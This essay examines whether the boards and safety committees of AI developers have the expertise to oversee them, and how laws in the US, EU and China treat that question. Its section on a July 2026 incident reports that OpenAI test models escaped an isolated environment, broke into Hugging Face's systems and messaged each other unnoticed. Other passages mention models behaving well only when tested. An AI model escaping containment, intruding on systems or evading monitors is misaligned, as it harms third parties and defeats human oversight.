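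OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on major safety decisions. OpenAI (2024) named board chair Bret Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as its first members, so Altman was helping to oversee his own management. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both led safety work at OpenAI, had left earlier that month. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The article also suggested that Altman's place on the committee might attract scrutiny.

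The committee became more expert and more independent within months. Paul Nakasone, a retired general whom OpenAI (2024) described as a leading expert in cybersecurity, joined in June. Zico Kolter joined later that summer. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make models safe and hard to fool. In September Kolter became chair, Altman left the committee, and the board gave it authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases its models.

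### What OpenAI agreed with California

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement with OpenAI setting out the terms on which California did not object to the reorganisation, and eight of the agreement's clauses deal with the overseers.

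Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, assessed how far OpenAI was complying with each clause in September 2026.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed | Not For Private Gain's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits | Potentially noncompliant |
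| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an approval right over the company's safety and security actions | Presumed compliant |
| 10 | The committee's chair is not a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information | Presumed compliant |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release | Compliant |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined |
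| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
| 16 | The company has conflict-of-interest policies, and its audit, pay and nominating committees consist only of independent directors | Uncertain |
| 21 | Directors who serve on both boards take annual training in their legal duties to each | Presumed compliant |

Under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Clause 11 lets the committee overrule that decision even when the model has passed the company's risk thresholds. To use this power well, directors have to judge whether the thresholds and the tests behind them were adequate, which is harder than checking that managers followed the procedure.

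Yet the agreement does not require any committee member to be able to make that judgement. It mentions expertise only twice. The outside lawyers who help train the directors must know corporate and nonprofit governance, and the attorney general may hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review major transactions. The directors' training covers whom they serve, but not AI. Clause 10 names Kolter, a specialist, as the first chair, but his successor could be anyone who does not sit on the company's board.

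The omission is understandable. The attorney general supervises charities and must make sure they use their assets for their stated purpose. Directors who put investors first obviously threaten that purpose. Charity law has long covered divided loyalty, but it has no established test of whether a director understands machine learning.

Even on independence, the agreement lets the company's board decide which of its members have ties that could compromise their judgement. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, which OpenAI defends in *Our structure* as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she said that for directors who serve on both boards, it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

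### The incident disclosed in July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

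Employees had seen warning signs well before that. In May a team noticed that models working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. In late June, staff who linked suspicious activity to the test advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI's usual monitoring of its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

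OpenAI has not said publicly whether the Safety and Security Committee knew of these signs before July. The answer matters for judging how useful expert directors are. If OpenAI's employees kept their observations to themselves, as Blue Bell's managers allegedly did with the listeria tests, Kolter's knowledge of machine learning could not have helped. If they told the committee, it failed to act on a warning in its chair's own field. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

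#### A part-time committee without staff

Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee has the capacity for such work. All its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit has hired people to run its grants, but in September 2026 it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified earlier that year that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

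The evidence for a shortage of staff is indirect, since OpenAI may give the committee help that it does not publicise. If there is a shortage, the nonprofit can end it, because another clause of the California agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. The nonprofit's board makes the final decision in any dispute. If the committee has no staff of its own, it has therefore either not asked for any or not persuaded the rest of the board.

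Staff could read test logs, talk to engineers and follow up on small anomalies between meetings, which five directors with other jobs cannot do. Facebook's privacy committee gets some of this help from the outside assessor that the Federal Trade Commission's order requires. OpenAI took a partial step in that direction in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. How much this helps OpenAI's committee will depend on whether the assessors' findings reach it without passing through managers first.

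#### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many others the committee's questions or requests for more data had delayed a release. He said that nobody had pushed back.

Neither Enron's board nor SVB's could show this much. Requests for missing data are also what one would hope to see from an expert chair, who knows which results a safety report should contain.

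But the testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Managers may have accepted the delays without pushback because they respect the committee, or because the delays caused them little trouble. The delays also concerned only releases, while the July incident involved models that OpenAI was still testing internally. A committee that concentrates on releases could easily miss what happens before them.

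### Paul Christiano's appointment

The first directors to join OpenAI after it disclosed the incident were two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported their appointment a day after the disclosure. OpenAI was considering a stock market flotation in 2027 and probably chose them with that in mind. Both joined the nonprofit's board as well as the company's. Not For Private Gain points out that both men's companies are OpenAI customers, prominent enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

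In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. According to the foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He kept his government post as a senior technical adviser, but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

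OpenAI's announcements of appointments, taken together, point to a committee of five.

| Member | Background | Director of the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Professor of machine learning; research on AI safety | No; observer |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher; government adviser | No; observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; former technology chief of Facebook | Yes |
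| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; cybersecurity | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former Sony executive | Yes |

This committee is strong by the standards of the other industries, and Boeing's settlement required much less expertise. Its two safety researchers could probably follow a technical dispute about a model's behaviour unaided, and a third member knows computer security. The two researchers are also the only members who do not sit on the company's board, so the most expert members are the most independent. Christiano is not fully independent, because he used to work at OpenAI, although he left five years before joining the board.

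Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, figures he described as subjective beliefs. He hoped to offer the committee "expertise and assistance in a critical moment".

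No rule required OpenAI to add an expert after its failure, but the seat the expert filled was partly the result of a mandate. Clause 14 gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and in early September it still did not have one. Delaware's parallel commitments, summarised in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), set the same deadline. OpenAI therefore had to find someone independent of the company's board, and it chose a safety researcher.

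The incident may have influenced the choice. Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to fill the seat with someone who knew about safety, and Christiano cited recent incidents as evidence that misaligned AI is more than a theoretical danger. The Foundation's announcement presents the appointment as building on the commitments to the two attorneys general and does not mention the incident.

The committee already had an expert when the incident happened: Kolter had chaired it for almost two years. As with Enron's accounting professor, his presence weakens the argument that ignorance on the board was the cause. A second researcher gives the committee more time and a second opinion, which may matter as much as the extra knowledge.

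OpenAI appointed experts voluntarily, so it can stop doing so. If Christiano and Kolter both left, OpenAI could replace them with two lawyers who had no technical background and still comply with every clause in the table. The agreement has no equivalent of the charter amendment that protects Facebook's privacy committee from dismissal. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", and his appointment proves little by that standard.

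### Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its main safeguard is a body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special share with no economic value, which entitles it to elect four of the company's seven directors. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first group.

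loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer, sets out who held each board seat in early October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the trustees later that month.

| Seats | Holders in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trustees | Neil Buddy Shah, chair (global health); Richard Fontaine (national security); Ben Bernanke (economics, central banking); Chris Stubbs (astrophysics); one vacancy |
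| Directors elected by the trust | Reed Hastings (co-founder of Netflix); Chris Liddell (former finance chief of Microsoft); Vas Narasimhan (chief executive of Novartis); one vacancy |
| Other directors | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei (founders and executives); Yasmin Razavi (venture investor) |

The board's leading expert on AI is thus Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom it oversees. The directors elected by the trust have relevant experience running large companies, including Narasimhan's, which must satisfy regulators that its drugs are safe before it can sell them. But none of these directors has the research background to contradict Amodei with confidence if he tells the board that a safety test was adequate. They would need to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers.

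The trust could elect a majority of the board, but its directors could not outvote the others while one seat was vacant. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, had resigned in May, which left three directors elected by the trust and three others. According to loops, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest.

#### Control after the flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of three directors. The trust kept the right to elect the other four, although one of those seats needs additional approval.

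Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the terms of the trust. To do so in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of a defined set of voting shares for a year, and must keep them until the case ends. Voting trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share have separate rights to enforce it (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

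Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee these decisions. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both the board and the trust only when its case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers already create.

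At OpenAI, by contrast, a committee can halt any release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for leaving such decisions to the board. The trust can change who sits on the board, but that is a slow way to influence an imminent release.

Sharma, who has written a book on AI and boards, proposes three tests of such a structure: whether someone has the authority to pause a release, whether the company has enough money to survive the delay, and whether managers who bypass the rules face consequences. Expertise is not one of his tests. His view is a useful corrective to the idea that better-informed directors would be enough, though a director still needs some knowledge to tell when a pause is justified.

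### A good-governance body or a safety body

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his response to the prospectus, that the founders will run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. The trust would take over once enough founders had left, but he thinks it still resembles "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

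The trustees' careers support this description. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve. Stubbs, who joined in October, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. He was Harvard's dean of science and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He uses AI in his research and has written about whether other scientists can reproduce results obtained with it. This background gives him a better grasp of evidence and statistics than most directors have, but it is not the same as having studied how AI systems deceive their overseers or evade controls.

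The trust has had a specialist before. Christiano was one of the first trustees, whom Anthropic announced in 2023. The company said it had chosen them partly for their understanding of AI's risks and likely course. Christiano left in 2024 to work for the government and now sits on OpenAI's committee.

The criticism matters more for some of the trust's duties than for others. Choosing directors takes independence and good judgement of people, and a former central banker may do it better than a machine learning researcher. The trustees can also ask specialists for advice. But they must decide whether to approve certain risk assessments, which means weighing a technical argument about how much danger a model adds. A trust without a safety researcher is at a disadvantage there, and its most convenient advisers are the managers who want its approval.

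Anthropic does not appear to have answered Mowshowitz publicly. In its statements about Stubbs a week earlier, Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and Shah emphasised his experience of running large scientific projects. These comments suggest that Anthropic values independent thought above specialised knowledge of AI. Enron's board, which had plenty of specialists but almost no dissent, lends some support to that preference.

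The trust also has problems with independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left it in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He was right to leave before taking the job, but trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason not to annoy its managers. Frazier called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

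Since Anthropic went public, the US rules on financial experts have also applied to its audit committee, but they do not cover whether any director understands the company's models.

### Board committees at the other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have described their oversight in unusual detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic.

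The assessment found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three companies, and at one of them only partially. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 percent on this criterion. Anthropic scored 25 percent, because its full board received safety reports but had no designated risk committee at the time. The other nine scored 10 percent or less, and in most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to release a model.

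These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from practice. A company with a careful board but a short policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether each commitment was present, not how good it was, so OpenAI's 90 percent shows that its committee exists and can overrule managers, but not that the members understand what they review.

The closest thing to a competence rule in the study applies to managers. The governance board of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, consists of its chief responsible AI officer, its heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and its general counsel. Reserving seats for these jobs brings in people with relevant knowledge, much as the nuclear regulator's rules put an engineer on each shift. But all four members work for the company, so the board is not independent of it.

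Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the median of 20 percent for risk governance.

- Google DeepMind, at 12 percent, refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review its policy, without explaining whether they oversee managers or only advise them. It has internal councils on responsibility and on the safety of very advanced AI. As a subsidiary, it ultimately answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.
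- Meta, at 15 percent, assigns decisions to a group of its own leaders and says it will consult outside experts where relevant. It is the one developer of the three whose directors are known to face a binding competence standard, because the Federal Trade Commission's order on Facebook still applies. That standard concerns privacy and does not extend to dangerous AI capabilities.
- xAI, Elon Musk's company, scored 16 percent. Its policy gives some detail on how to respond to an incident, but is vague about who decides whether a model can go ahead.

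### Advisory ethics boards

Several technology companies have tried to get outside expertise from ethics boards, which usually advise managers and have no legal power over them. The shortest-lived was Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced in March 2019, whose members included AI researchers, a philosopher and a former diplomat. Employees petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, and the choice of a drone company's chief executive also drew criticism. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google abolished the council little more than a week after announcing it.

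The council had enough technical knowledge for its purpose, but it failed because Google's employees did not accept some of its members as judges of the ethics of the company's work. A rule that calls for members with varied backgrounds can produce the same conflict, since a panel that represents different parts of society will include people whom others strongly dislike. American research boards have avoided much of this trouble, perhaps because each reviews specific studies under published criteria, while Google's council had a broad subject and no decisions to make.

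Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, kept an ethics board for about three years. The board met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between, and Axon paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. In 2022, without first consulting the board, the company announced plans to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which was the strongest sanction they had and ended the board's work.

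Meta's Oversight Board is more powerful. Meta set up a separate trust to fund it for several years at a time, and agreed by contract to follow its rulings on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram. The board's members serve part-time for three-year terms, and its bylaws require them to come from different regions of the world. Meta wrote this composition rule for itself. The board has no authority over whether Meta releases an AI model.

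Contracts also give limited power. A company that breaks one usually has to pay compensation, and it may be willing to do so to launch a valuable product. Rights that come from a special class of shares, like those of Anthropic's trust, are normally easier to enforce. Microsoft's ethics committee, Aether, has neither kind of right. Its engineers and researchers know the technology well, and it advises the company's leaders through working groups on subjects such as bias and reliability, but the leaders can ignore its advice.

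## What AI laws and agreements say about overseers' competence

No law in force is known to require an AI developer's directors to understand AI. Lawmakers have instead asked for competence in people other than directors, such as the scientists who advise the European Commission or the bank employee who supervises a credit-scoring system. In the newest American agreement, six companies promised to have a committee of directors oversee their safety controls, but the promise does not cover what those directors should know.

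### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from three of these companies got out of their test environments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements.

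The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire story that relays the accord's text almost clause by clause, lists the layers in an order familiar from corporate accounting.

| Layer | What the Accord asks for | Counterpart in financial reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Internal controls over the accounts |
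| 2 | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Internal audit |
| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | The outside audit firm |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them | The audit committee |

The Accord borrows the structure of financial auditing but not the rules on who may fill the roles. An American company's outside auditors need accounting licences and must work for a registered firm, and the law defines both independence and financial expertise for the company's audit committee. The Accord describes its fourth layer only as "independent" and does not define the term.

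So a company could probably comply by designating its existing audit committee. Those directors know how to question an auditor, which is useful, but the company chose them to oversee its accounts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has two safety researchers, but the Accord did not require them and would not stop the company from replacing them.

The third layer has the same gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications,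 but the examples are realistic, and accounting had to deal with both problems.

As remedies, she proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and outside review of the assessors' work. She thinks a good assessment needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and evidence. Neither background is enough for every part of an AI system.

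Even with better assessors, the committee would still have to make some decisions itself. Desai describes an evaluator who finds a serious vulnerability in a model while the developer disputes the finding or presses for a narrower scope. If that dispute reached the board, the directors would hear two technical accounts from people who know more than they do, one of them from the managers they work with all year. A director who could follow the argument would be most useful in that situation.

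#### Deadlines and enforcement

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

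The promise about directors is the weakest of these. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" having the minimum standards in place, but each "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. One meeting of any independent committee would satisfy that, and a company that missed the date could still claim to have kept its promise because it had tried.

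Nobody has announced a way to enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball (2026) notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of the models left out the FTC, which has the most experience holding technology companies to their promises. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

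The signatories disagree about whether more should follow. The pact's text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets Sacks's remark as declaring the job done. If Congress codified the four layers as they stand, it would reserve a role for directors without requiring any qualifications, roughly as the stock exchanges' rules on audit committees did before 1999.

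The task force could fill the gap. Its chairman, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, used to run the SEC, so he knows the rule on financial experts well. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, at the start of a 120-day window, and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". A recommendation about directors would fit there, though nobody involved has publicly suggested one.

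### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

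The statute touches on oversight in two places. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its own procedures. A company could describe a board committee of experts or just write a paragraph about its chief executive, and either would be lawful if true. The statute also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

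The second provision addresses the failure alleged at Blue Bell, because it gets warnings to directors without depending on managers' goodwill. But it doesn't help directors judge those warnings. If an engineer warns that models are exchanging messages during tests, a director may not be able to tell whether that matters. OpenAI's own staff misjudged that sign in May 2026.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the Act. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and detailed rules might be wrong or outdated within months. The state therefore trusts the companies to design their own practices and publish the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. This description matches the statute, though two of the report's contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

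The argument reasonably supports leaving test methods to the companies, but it is less convincing about boards, because the expertise it relies on belongs to the companies' researchers. Directors are supposed to check the people who employ those researchers, and they may lack that expertise themselves. Anthropic's trust-elected directors, for example, have no research background in AI. A rule about directors' knowledge would also go out of date more slowly than a rule about a particular test.

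New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, which Ziosi and colleagues trace to SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to supervise large developers. Neither state's law is known to set qualifications for directors.

The office's parent department already has a competence rule for boards in another field. Its cybersecurity regulation requires the governing bodies of the banks and insurers it supervises to have "sufficient understanding of cybersecurity-related matters" to oversee them. The rule is mild because it lets these bodies use advisers, but the department has at least some practice in asking what directors know.

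#### Auditors and verifiers

In 2026 California also passed two laws on the outsiders who check AI systems, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their "independence, transparency, and integrity".

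Desai found these qualities undefined in the Accord, so California has gone further than the White House on the third layer. However, the three qualities the governor's office names do not include competence. An auditor can be honest and free of conflicts and still not know how to detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A registry lets the state exclude unqualified auditors, but only if the state asks applicants for proof of skill as well as independence. In the undercover investigation of research ethics boards, federal officials registered a board that did not exist, which shows the risk of a registry that checks neither.

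On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for stricter AI laws. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom accused the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to companies.

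As summarised by the governor's office, the proposals would take several safety decisions partly out of directors' hands but set no requirements for the directors themselves. This is consistent, since a state that distrusts companies' judgement will prefer its own inspectors to better-informed boards. But a developer's board would still decide, long before any emergency, how much to spend on safety and whether to go beyond the baseline. The proposals are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what becomes of them. California's agreement with OpenAI gives a committee power to halt releases but includes no requirement for its members' expertise. It remains the state's most direct intervention in a developer's board.

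### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has more competence requirements than any American law or agreement, but almost all of them apply to people who do not run AI developers.

The EU AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that score applicants for loans or jobs. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 4, on AI literacy, likewise concerns staff and others who operate and use AI systems.

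Requiring authority as well as competence is sensible, because Flowers's deputies at the Co-operative Bank were competent enough to see a bad decision coming but lacked the authority to stop it. But Articles 14 and 26 cover only the oversight of one system in use. A loan officer who supervises a scoring model must be competent to do so, but no equivalent clause applies to the directors of the company that trained the model.

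Notified bodies are private organisations that governments authorise to assess whether high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. Article 31 requires them to be independent of the provider and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They must also have enough staff at all times with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of data and of the legal requirements. This is a collective competence standard, similar in form to the one for European bank boards, and a public authority checks that a body meets it before the body can start work. Most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products may assess their own systems, so notified bodies matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI built into products such as medical devices.

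The Act's rule on competent human overseers does not bind anyone yet, because the duties for high-risk systems have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, for systems classed by their use, and to August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

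The Act provides a scientific panel of independent experts for the most capable models. The Commission chooses up to 60 members for their current scientific or technical expertise in AI and their independence from any AI provider. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can send it a formal alert when they suspect that a model poses an EU-wide risk. The panel's combined requirements for expertise and independence are the strictest of any body in these texts. However, it serves the regulator and can affect what a company does only if the regulator acts.

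#### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not mention their boards. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does mention boards, and companies can sign it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

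The safety chapter's eighth commitment asks signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Each company must assign the roles of overseeing its risk processes, managing the risks, and providing assurance that the processes work. It can give the oversight role to its board or to another suitable independent body. The Code presumes that a company has assigned responsibility adequately if, among other conditions, a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, has the oversight role. The board must also ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

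This is more precise than the White House Accord and has some legal weight, since the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. But it has the same omission as the Accord, so an audit committee of accountants and retired executives would meet the requirement if it had been formally given the job.

An appendix to the Code describes the expertise expected of the teams who test the models. It asks for technical skill combined with knowledge of the particular risk, and gives two examples of suitable qualifications. The first is a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience, and the second is three years' work in a directly relevant field. These criteria would exclude most current directors of AI developers, which may be one reason why nobody applied them to directors. A better reason is that directors do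 not run evaluations and need a different, probably shallower, kind of knowledge. The Code could have described that knowledge too, but it left the subject to each company.

### China's ethics review committees

China has gone furthest towards requiring expertise in a body inside the developer, though that body is not the board of directors. The rule originated in medical ethics.

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui, then at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The edit was medically unnecessary because established methods could protect the children from their father's infection. The girls could also pass any harmful change to their descendants. He Jiankui had presented an approval from a hospital's ethics committee, but the hospital denied that its committee had reviewed the project.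 An official investigation concluded in January 2019 that he had forged the ethics documents, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

Chinese measures from 2016 already required a medical ethics committee to have at least seven members, drawn from biomedicine, ethics, law, sociology and the public outside the institution. As at Enron, the qualification was in place before the failure and did not prevent it. The case was a failure of checking, since a committee's composition makes no difference if researchers can fabricate its approval.

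The government nonetheless rewrote the rules on membership as well as those on checking. Measures issued in February 2023 for research involving people extended ethics review more clearly to universities and research institutes as well as hospitals. They kept the minimum of seven members and named life science, medicine, bioethics and law as the fields from which to draw them. Members must be capable of ethical review and take regular training.

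A second set of rules, the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, took effect on December 1, 2023, and covers AI. A company or other organisation that works on AI must set up a review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members. They must include peers with the relevant scientific background and experts in fields such as ethics and law, and some must come from outside the organisation. At least five members, including some from each of these categories, must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must vote for approval.

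These details make the Chinese rule stronger than its American model in some respects. A US research board can hold a valid meeting with a nonscientist present and no specialist in the matter under review, while the Chinese quorum includes the experts. The organisation must also register its committee on a national platform within 30 days, which is at least an attempt to deal with invented approvals. Some projects need a second review by outside experts arranged by the authorities, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger people.

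The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then drew up separate measures for AI, first published as a draft in August 2025. Under the draft, committees were to include members with backgrounds in AI technology and its applications, ethics and law, and organisations could use an outside service centre instead of reviewing projects themselves.

How much this restrains a Chinese developer is uncertain. The company appoints its own committee, most members can be employees, and "ethically sensitive" is vague enough that a company could decide a project needs no review. The listed concerns also go beyond safety, covering the state's interest in public opinion as well as physical harm. Most importantly, the committee reviews projects one at a time and cannot dismiss the chief executive or set the budget. None of these measures requires anyone on a Chinese AI company's board to understand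 its models.

### Rules that reach developers' directors by another route

Some laws set standards for directors who happen to oversee AI developers. The rules on Anthropic's audit committee and Meta's privacy committee are two examples, but neither requires members to have used a language model.

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, comes closer to requiring expertise. Article 20 makes the management bodies of important companies approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and requires their members to take training that gives them enough knowledge to identify risks and judge how well the company manages them. The directive covers providers of cloud computing, search engines and social networks, so it applies to parts of Google, Microsoft and Meta. A director can comply by attending a course, but the rule shows that lawmakers can require technical knowledge of technology companies'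 directors. The EU's AI Act, adopted two years later, does not require it.

### What the FTC's inquiry could lead to

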